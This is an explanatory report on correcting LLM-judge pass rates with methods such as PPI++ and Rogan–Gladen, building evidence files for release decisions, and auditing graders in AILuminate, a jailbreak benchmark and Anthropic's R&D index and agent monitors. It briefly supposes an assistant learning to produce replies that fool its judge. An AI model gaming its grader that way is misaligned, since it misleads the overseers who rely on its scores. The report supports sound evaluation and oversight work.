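Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the two error rates. It measures how far the judge's pass rate is from the staff's on the labelled answers and subtracts the difference:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the 1,000 − (judge's pass rate on the 200 − staff's pass rate on the 200)

The judge passed 93% of the 200 labelled answers and staff accepted 90%, so the corrected estimate is the reported 92% minus 3 points, or 89%. The variance is p(1 − p)/n + v/m, where m is the number of labelled answers and v is the variance of the judge's error on a single answer. That error is +1 for a false accept, −1 for a false reject and 0 otherwise. The judge made 14 errors, so v is 14/200 − 0.03², or 0.069. The standard error is 2.0 points, and the interval runs from 85.0% to 93.0%.

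This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the same kind of answers as those being scored. If the company had instead labelled 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable answers, its judge would have passed about 148 of them, overstating the pass rate by 24 points. Subtracting 24 points from 92% would give 68%, which is far too low, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be 88%.

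A refinement called PPI++ can make better use of the judge than subtracting the whole error. It starts from the staff's pass rate and adjusts it according to whether the judge graded the 1,000 answers higher or lower than the 200. The size of the adjustment depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the staff's. If the two sets of grades are unrelated, the adjustment is zero and the result is the staff's pass rate. With a large sample, PPI++ therefore does at least as well as the staff's labels alone, which isn't true of the other two methods.

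### The company's corrected score

All of these estimates can be written in one form, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses to compare the methods:

estimate = staff's pass rate on the 200 + λ × (judge's pass rate on the 1,000 − judge's pass rate on the 200)

Only the weight λ differs. It is 1/J for Rogan–Gladen, 1 for prediction-powered inference and 0 for the labels alone, and PPI++ chooses the value that gives the smallest variance. These are the company's results, assuming that it drew the 200 answers at random and separately from the 1,000:

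| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | – | 92.0% | 90.3% to 93.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.09 | 87.9% | 80.2% to 95.6% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 89.0% | 85.0% to 93.0% |
| PPI++ | 0.55 | 89.4% | 85.9% to 93.0% |
| Staff labels alone | 0 | 90.0% | 85.8% to 94.2% |

The raw interval lies entirely above 90%, so the assistant seems to pass. Every other interval includes values on both sides of 90%, so the company can't tell whether the assistant meets the standard.

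The four lower estimates differ only because the judge passed 92% of the 1,000 answers and 93% of the 200. Chance could easily produce a one-point gap, but Rogan–Gladen turns it into a 2.1-point drop in the estimate. The company could report anything from 87.9% to 90.0% if it picked the estimate it liked best, so it should choose a method in advance.

The intervals also assume that the staff's labels are correct. If an adjudicator changed two of the 200 labels from acceptable to unacceptable, the estimate from prediction-powered inference would fall by one percentage point.

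Rogan–Gladen has the widest interval here, and this holds generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for large random samples, it has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance. They also prove that, for pass-or-fail grades, no standard estimator has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary prediction-powered inference. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

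Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and the researchers used human labels for a random 10% of each set of 414 to 494 comparisons. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had these average widths:

| Method | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |
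| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the raw interval never contained the true win rate, so correction was necessary. But an ordinary interval based on the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have been at most about 26 points wide, so even with the best method, these judges seem to have added nothing to the labels. They graded this task poorly, with estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46.

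### Which extra labels would help most

More than half of the variance of the company's Rogan–Gladen estimate comes from the judge's specificity, which rests on 20 unacceptable answers. This table shows the margin of error if the company collects more data and the rates stay the same:

| What the company adds | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ | Staff labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ±7.7 points | ±3.6 | ±4.2 |
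| 9,000 more judge grades | ±6.9 | ±3.5 | ±4.2 |
| 200 more random answers labelled by staff | ±6.0 | ±2.6 | ±2.9 |
| 100 more unacceptable answers labelled by staff | ±5.8 | – | – |

Judge grades are cheap, but the company already has nearly all the benefit it can get from them. For Rogan–Gladen, 100 more unacceptable answers would help slightly more than 200 random ones. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two kinds:

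m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)] × m₁

They suggest labelling about 10 answers of each kind first to get rough error rates, then applying the rule. For the company, the rule gives 41 unacceptable answers for every 100 acceptable ones, compared with 11 now. The rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 100%, but this judge's specificity isn't. Minimising the variance directly gives 47 per 100, or about 64 unacceptable answers among the 200. That would reduce the margin from 7.7 points to 6.5.

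Finding 100 more unacceptable answers requires labeling about 1,000 random answers. Together with the first 200, those labels would give a margin of 1.7 points without the judge. Taking failures from an older version of the assistant would take less labeling, but it only works if the judge has the same specificity on both versions.

Using the judge's grade to choose which answers staff label is more practical. Among the labeled answers, staff accepted 94.6% of those the judge passed and 28.6% of those it failed. Weighting these shares by the judge's 920 passes and 80 fails gives 89.3%, close to the PPI++ estimate. But the second share is based on only 14 answers, so labeling one more failed answer would at first reduce the estimate's variance about five times as much as labeling one more passed answer.

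This advantage disappears after about 18 labels, which would narrow the margin from 3.7 points to 3.4. The company should label about 18 more of the failed answers and then go back to labelling mostly passed ones. It has to keep the two groups separate in the calculation, because adding the extra failed answers to the 200-answer table would distort the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

How many labels the company needs in total depends on how good the assistant is. If the true share is 92%, about 700 random labels would give a margin of two points, just enough to separate it from 90%. But the estimate varies from sample to sample, so the interval would still include 90% about half the time. If the true share is 89.5%, separating it from 90% would require a margin of half a point, which would take more than 14,000 labels. In that case, the company would do better to improve the assistant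 than to keep measuring it.

### When two systems share one set of labels

Rogan–Gladen seems to offer a way to save on labels. If sensitivity and specificity belong to the judge, the company could measure them once and reuse them for every new version of the assistant. The estimated difference between versions A and B would then be

θ_B − θ_A = (p_B − p_A) / J

Dividing by J would also scale any small difference in how the judge treats the two versions. Fiedler tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Two judges read each system's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for the test. The shared calibration used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma a possible replacement.

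These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge. The differences are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's J on Gemma | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Judge's J on Qwen | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
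| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected comparison put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The raw comparison was also wrong, but by much less. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. When Fiedler applied Qwen's error rates to Gemma, the formula treated the correct answers that the judge had rejected as wrong. It estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24.4%, when the true figure was 76.6%.

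Fiedler derives the size of this error. If B's error rates are used to correct A's score, the estimate for A will be wrong by

[θ_A × (A's sensitivity − B's) − (1 − θ_A) × (A's specificity − B's)] / J_B

For Gemma in biology, this comes to about −46 points. The actual error was −52, and the difference is presumably due to chance. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the comparison, with an estimate of −21.8 points.

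Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference with an interval. In biology, the interval for Mistral Large was −0.46 to −0.13, which is clear evidence against sharing the calibration. In mathematics, the interval included zero, yet the shared calibration still produced a confident difference between two practically equal models. An interval that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify sharing, especially when the systems are close. The check also requires labels for both systems, which offsets some of the labeling that sharing would save.

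PPI++ was the most reliable method in the study, but in biology its interval also missed the true difference. Both judges' estimates were too high by a similar amount and relied on the same labelled questions, so an unlucky draw of those questions is a likely cause. When J is this low, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled answers, and a better formula can't make up for having too few of them.

The company should treat an updated assistant as a new system and label a fresh random sample of its answers. If it asks both versions the same questions, it should calculate the interval from the differences on individual questions, because both versions tend to fail on the same hard questions and their scores are therefore not independent.

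### How many labels a judge can save

Even with a correct method and separate labels, a judge can replace only some of the human grading. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on the saving. They consider every unbiased method that uses a random sample of labels and pass-or-fail grades, with no further information about the questions. Adding a judge can make each label worth at most

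1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. This holds even with unlimited judge grades.

They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true grades at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds. Such a judge can at most double the effective number of labels. Suppose an assistant gives 10 unacceptable answers in 100, and the judge makes 10 mistakes. If the judge catches all the unacceptable answers, its mistakes are 10 acceptable answers that it fails, so only half of its fails are right. ρ² is then 0.44, and 100 labels combined with the judge's grades are worth at most 180 labels alone. If the 10 mistakes are all false accepts, the judge passes everything and its grades are worthless.

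The limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. Even a judge with 98% agreement is subject to it when grading a system that succeeds 99% of the time. When Dorner and colleagues used existing models as judges on two benchmarks, the possible gain was below two in every case except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Asking the judge for a probability instead of a pass or fail helped, but the gain stayed below two for the strongest models.

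This limit does not apply to the company's judge, because the judge agrees with staff on 93% of answers and the assistant succeeds on about 90%. Dorner and colleagues give a looser limit for such cases. This judge makes 0.7 times as many mistakes as the assistant, so it could multiply the value of the labels by at most 2/0.7, or about 2.9. The actual gain is much smaller. In the 200-answer table, ρ² is 0.32, so the 200 labels are worth at most 292 labels, or about 271 with only 1,000 judge grades.

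Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge can save more when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, when developers have enough data to train a specialised grader, or when the evaluated system is weak. Sampling separately from different groups of questions might also help, though in their experiments it rarely more than doubled the value of labels.

Later work mostly supports the view that savings are modest, but shows that they depend heavily on the task. Lee and colleagues asked when Rogan–Gladen with unlimited judge grades would beat using the same number of labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between chatbots, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. By their formula, when the true share is 90%, a judge with equal sensitivity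 and specificity needs about 93% on both to beat direct use of the labels.

The savings seem to be even smaller for comparisons between agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studies judges that grade successive versions of an agent. On two of its benchmarks, the median gain from adding a judge was about half as large for the difference between two agents as for a single agent's score. On a third, it was less than that. Only tasks where one agent succeeds and the other fails contribute to the difference, and on one benchmark the judges were worse at telling good work from bad on these tasks.

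Adding assumptions is one way around the limit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate, subject to constraints, and can let them vary between groups of answers. Reliable outside knowledge, such as a guarantee that specificity is above 80%, could presumably reduce the number of labels needed below the minimum in Dorner and colleagues' theorem. But the estimate could be biased if the guarantee were false, as it would be for the company's own judge.

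### When to use human grades directly

The simplest test of a correction is to compare its interval with one calculated from the random labels alone. If the corrected interval isn't clearly narrower, the correction adds assumptions and complexity without a useful gain in precision. The company's Rogan–Gladen interval fails this test because it is nearly twice as wide as the labels-only interval. PPI++ passes, but only reduces the margin of error from 4.2 points to 3.6. That reduction is worth having if the company has already paid for the judge's grades, but it isn't a good reason to build a judge.

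A low J is another reason not to correct the score. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so if the interval for J includes values near zero, the corrected score could be almost anything. Fiedler cites earlier work in veterinary epidemiology which found that the corrected score can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. He advises against trying several estimators and choosing the most favourable result, and recommends making a weaker claim instead.

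The company should also grade directly when it can't get labels that represent the answers in question. No formula will help if the assistant has changed since staff labelled its answers, or if it has learned to produce replies that fool the judge. A formula also won't help with rare but serious failures. If one answer in 1,000 invents a medical instruction, a random sample of 200 will probably contain no such answers, so the company won't learn whether the judge detects them.

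Correction makes the most sense when an evaluator has a good judge, needs to grade many more answers than people could read, and has the budget to label a new random sample of answers from each system. The company has a mediocre judge and only one assistant to assess, so it should spend the rest of its budget on having staff label randomly chosen answers, and use PPI++ to get what little precision the judge can add.

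## Assembling the evidence for a release or certification decision

The manager who decides whether to launch the company's assistant probably hasn't read any of the 1,000 answers. If she hears only that the assistant scored 92% against a standard of 90%, she will approve the launch. The corrected estimate of 89.4% should make her hesitate, but she can't tell how much to trust that figure either unless she knows which judge produced the grades, who checked them, and what nobody has tested.

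### The company's evidence file

She needs a short file that lets a sceptical reader trace the conclusion back to the grades. A safety case does the same job at greater length. With the counts from the earlier examples, the company's file might look like this:

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | For six months, this version of the assistant will answer at least 90% of help-line questions acceptably, so staff needn't check each reply |
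| Evaluated system | Model version, instructions, tools and hosting provider |
| Graders | The judge's model version, provider, settings, full prompt and rubric; the code of the refund check |
| Tasks | 1,000 questions drawn at random from e-mail records |
| Reference labels | 200 random answers, labelled by staff who couldn't see the judge's grades: 176 correct passes, 10 correct fails, 10 false accepts, 4 false rejects |
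| Sensitivity | 97.8% (95% interval 94.4% to 99.1%) |
| Specificity | 50% (30% to 70%) |
| Audit results | The judge passed 61 of 100 answers with a planted factual error. The refund check passed two of four wrong test candidates before the company repaired it |
| Raw score | 92.0% (90.3% to 93.7%) |
| Corrected score | 89.4% (85.9% to 93.0%), using PPI++ |
| Known gaps | No phone questions and no live trial. Nobody has compared the refunds the assistant reported with the payment records, or tried to trick the judge |

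Suppose the company decided before grading to launch without staff checks only if the whole interval for the corrected score was above 90%. The interval starts at 85.9%, so the manager should refuse to remove the checks. The people who want to remove them have to show that the assistant meets the standard, even if the file doesn't prove that the assistant misses it.

She can still allow a live trial that is limited to e-mails and has staff approve every draft and refund, which would also produce the missing labels. If 92% of the assistant's answers are truly acceptable, labels for about 1,400 randomly chosen answers would give the company an 80% chance of an interval entirely above 90%. A help line that receives 100 e-mails a day would collect that many in two weeks. Busy staff may approve drafts too readily, so a colleague who can't see their decisions should relabel a sample. Comparing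 the reported refunds with the payment records should come first, because it takes little work and addresses the most serious open doubt.

The file needs details about the grader because nobody can repeat or investigate the grading without them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep the judge's logs as well as the evaluated system's, along with the model version, provider, prompt templates, scoring settings and exact version of the code. With those logs, the manager could pick any answer that passed and see what the judge was given. For agents, the file should also list the tools and shortcuts the tester allowed. Hamin and Edelman want evaluators to standardise these rules for each benchmark, which would make scores easier to compare and cheating easier to identify.

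### Matching the evidence to the cost of a false accept

How much evidence is enough depends on who pays for a wrong pass and whether anyone can undo the damage. The company can apologise for a wrong opening time and reissue a missing refund. A patient who takes the wrong dose may not recover. These requirements seem proportionate:

| Use of the verdict | If the verdict is wrongly favourable | Evidence to require |
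|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two internal versions | The team loses some work | A small labelled sample from each version |
| Drafting replies that staff approve | Staff catch most bad replies | The file above |
| Answering customers without staff checks | Customers pay, but the company can usually put it right | A corrected interval above the standard, a live trial and a closed refund question |
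| Giving medical advice, or certifying a system for others | People suffer harm that nobody can reverse, often without having seen the file | All of that, plus a separate error limit for each serious fault, attacks on the grader, and labels collected by outsiders |

An overall error rate isn't enough for the last row, because a judge can be accurate on average and still miss the one fault that matters. The company would have to test the judge on answers with that fault. If the judge catches all of 29 such answers, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of them. To be equally confident that it misses fewer than 1%, the company would need it to catch all of 299. If the judge misses one, the required test sizes rise to 46 and 473. The test answers also have to be independent of one another and resemble the system's real mistakes, which gets harder as the fault gets rarer.

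When low scores are the reassuring result, as in a test of hacking ability, the evaluator should apply these limits to false rejects.

### When to validate again

An evidence file describes one grader, one evaluated system and one set of tasks. A change to any of them makes some of the evidence out of date, though rarely all of it:

| Change | What the company can keep | What it has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
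| New judge model, provider or prompt | Reference labels and test candidates | The judge's grades on both, the error rates and the attacks |
| New version of the assistant | Test candidates and the rubric | A random labelled sample of the new version's answers, and the corrected score |
| New kinds of question | Evidence about the old kinds | Labels and error rates for the new kinds, and the overall weighting |
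| New returns policy | Answers the policy doesn't affect | The rubric, then the labels and grades for affected answers |
| Assistant trained on the judge's grades | The rubric | Labels on new answers, and attacks on the judge |

Replacing the judge takes fairly little work because the staff's labels don't depend on it. The company can give the new judge the same 200 answers and recalculate the table in an hour. But if it tries ten judges this way and keeps the best, it needs new labels for the final error rates. Replacing the assistant takes more work because, as Fiedler's comparisons showed, the company can't safely reuse the old labels.

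Some changes happen without notice, for example when a provider updates a model but keeps its name. To detect them, the company could have the judge regrade 50 stored answers every week. If more grades change than in ordinary repeated runs, the company should measure the error rates again. The International Network recommends periodic human review alongside automated grading. Reviewing a random sample of live answers each month would also show changes in what customers ask.

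### What official texts ask of the grader

The International Network's guide, published in July 2026, is more specific about graders than the other official texts. It recommends that evaluators validate automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, and calls this one of the most important differences from human grading. It also asks them to check the grader for bias and calibration, and to treat the choice to automate as a design decision, because automation can lead evaluators to measure qualities that software scores easily. The guide is advisory and sets no maximum error rate, so comparing the company's judge with human graders would satisfy the first recommendation even though the judge's specificity is 50%.

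NIST's AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is also voluntary, so it can influence careful evaluators but can't oblige a developer to test its judge. The document covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The International Network's guide still cited that draft in July.

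The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further for the developers who sign it. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements plausibly cover the grader. Without knowing a judge's error rates, evaluators can't tell whether a result reflects the evaluated system or the judge, and results may be hard to reproduce if the provider can change the judge without notice. But a signatory could meet these general requirements with much less evidence than the company's file contains.

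Legally required audits can also leave the grader untested unless the law mentions it. An auditor could truthfully confirm that the company ran its judge on 1,000 answers, followed its written procedure and got 920 passes, without checking whether those 920 answers deserved to pass. The 2026 California and Illinois laws on independent verification or audit will improve automated grading only to the extent that they require auditors to test the grader as well as check the paperwork.

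### AILuminate and its confidential judges

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops industry benchmarks, runs AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's first full version. Several language models, some of them fine-tuned for the task, grade each response as violating or not violating a written standard. Three people labelled each training example, and the majority label was used. MLCommons chose a way of combining the models that kept false accepts low and gave repeatable results, but it also produced many false rejects.

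Ghosh and colleagues call grading error the largest source of error they observed, and they warn that a system's error band can span several grades. On its public page, MLCommons says only that the evaluator has "acceptable accuracy".

AILuminate bases most of its grades on a system's rate of violating responses divided by that of a reference system. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", 1.5 to 3 earns "Fair", and anything higher earns "Poor". Using a ratio reduces the effect of grading errors less than Ghosh and colleagues suggest. They argue that the reduction is substantial because the reference has the same bias. Suppose the judges wrongly flag 5% of safe responses and miss 16% of violating ones. If the reference violates the standard 2% of the time and another system 8%, the true ratio is 4, which is "Poor". But the judges would flag 6.6% and 11.3% of the responses, for a ratio of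 1.7, and the second system would get "Fair". Wrongly flagging safe responses pulls every ratio toward 1, so systems worse than the reference look better than they are, and systems better than the reference look worse. The top grade, "Excellent", uses an absolute limit of 0.1% violating responses, so even a perfectly safe system would normally miss it if the judges wrongly flagged more than one safe response in 1,000.

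*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a system's safeguards. It reports that its judges passed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, measured against human labels for 859 responses. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 and agreed well on the final judgment (reliability of 0.88), then a single person labelled each of the rest. The team also used these labels to choose among candidate judges, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher. The labelled set doesn't include two of the benchmark's attacks.

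These error rates can't be right for the benchmark's own responses. A grader that passes 62.1% of safe responses, and a smaller share of violating ones, can't pass more than 62.1% of any set. Yet the judges passed 81.35% of the responses under attack and 88.92% of those to the unmodified requests. With the published error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula would estimate that 142% of the responses under attack were safe. Unless one of the published figures is wrong, the labelled responses must have been much harder to grade, perhaps because they included fewer plain refusals.

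The headline result is therefore hard to interpret. The share of violating responses rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, but it fell for three of the eight systems. Maple and colleagues suggest that these three may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or that the judges may have failed to decode harmful replies. They say they can't tell from the data which explanation is right. They also caution against treating the rates as precise, and plan a larger set of adjudicated labels and a new evaluator for the next version.

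MLCommons publishes the grading stages, scoring rules and error rates, but shows the component models and prompts only to authorised reviewers, because developers could otherwise tune their systems to the judges instead of the standard. That is a good reason to keep the prompts secret. Publishing the error rates doesn't help anyone cheat, and it lets outsiders notice the impossible 62.1%.

### Anthropic's rating of its own research

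Developers also publish figures that depend on model graders and can't be reproduced by outsiders. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure comes from a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Its scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic applied the scale to internal records, including Slack messages, and says its own models made the ratings.

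Outsiders can examine the scale and ask whether "leads" is a fair name for AL4, but they can't see the records. Neither Mint nor Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports how often the ratings agree with human ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

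The low February figure is a partial check on the rater. A rater that wrongly put 5% of lower-level work at AL4 would have reported about 5% even if Claude had led nothing. If the same rater graded both months, it therefore overrated less than about 1% of the work in February. It could have overrated more in August, when AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, much of it at AL3, the level easiest to confuse with AL4. If the rater mistakenly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks and made no other errors, the true AL4 share in August would be about 19%. That would still be a large rise, but someone who needs the exact share, for example to trigger a safety measure, would need labels from people who know the work.

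Anthropic published monitoring figures alongside the index. According to Mint, an automated monitor checked more than a billion decisions by the company's AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of them. These figures measure the monitors' activity but don't show how many harmful actions they miss. To estimate that, Anthropic would have to plant harmful actions or have people review a random sample of what the monitors allowed.

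### Who should check the grader

One reason to use independent graders is that developers have an incentive to report good scores. A developer that picks the judge, the correction method and the treatment of disputed answers can move a score by several points without lying. A judge from the evaluated model's own family may also favour that model, as Ansari and colleagues found in medicine. Outsiders have little evidence beyond what developers report. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

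Developers can reply that outsiders don't have access to confidential work, lack the expertise to grade it, and can't keep a test secret. Each objection is partly valid. An outsider can't tell from a press release whether Claude led a research project, and few people outside the leading laboratories could judge that even with the project's records. A benchmark also becomes less useful if the prompts given to its judges leak.

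An outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report suggests that these obstacles are manageable. METR (2026) examined the section on risks from automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating it fully. It identified these problems without repeating the survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes its access, which included redacted passages, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

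Outside evaluators' access may improve, as Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. Campbell (2026) writes in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic believes other laboratories could reproduce the index with their own data and third-party validation. A useful first task for the index would be to draw a few hundred work records at random, have people rate them without seeing the model's ratings, and publish a table of agreements and errors.

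That task shows why outsiders need control over the labels and over which outputs people check, but don't have to build or run the grader. The developer can keep its judge's prompt and its unpublished work confidential, and its own specialists can explain technical points to the raters. This arrangement is also better than handing the whole evaluation to an outside judge with unknown error rates. AILuminate's judges belong to no single developer, but they flagged more than a third of the safe responses in the labelled set.

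An outside reviewer isn't necessarily independent either. Google DeepMind staff contributed to the jailbreak benchmark, which tested Google's models among others. An outside reviewer may also depend on the developer for payment or for permission to publish. For example, OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence file should state who the reviewers were, who paid them, what they could see, and whether the developer could block or edit their report.

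For a help line with staff approval, an outside check of this kind is probably not worth doing. If the company later wants to remove the staff, it should let someone with no stake in the launch choose the next 200 answers and withhold the labels until the judge has graded those answers.
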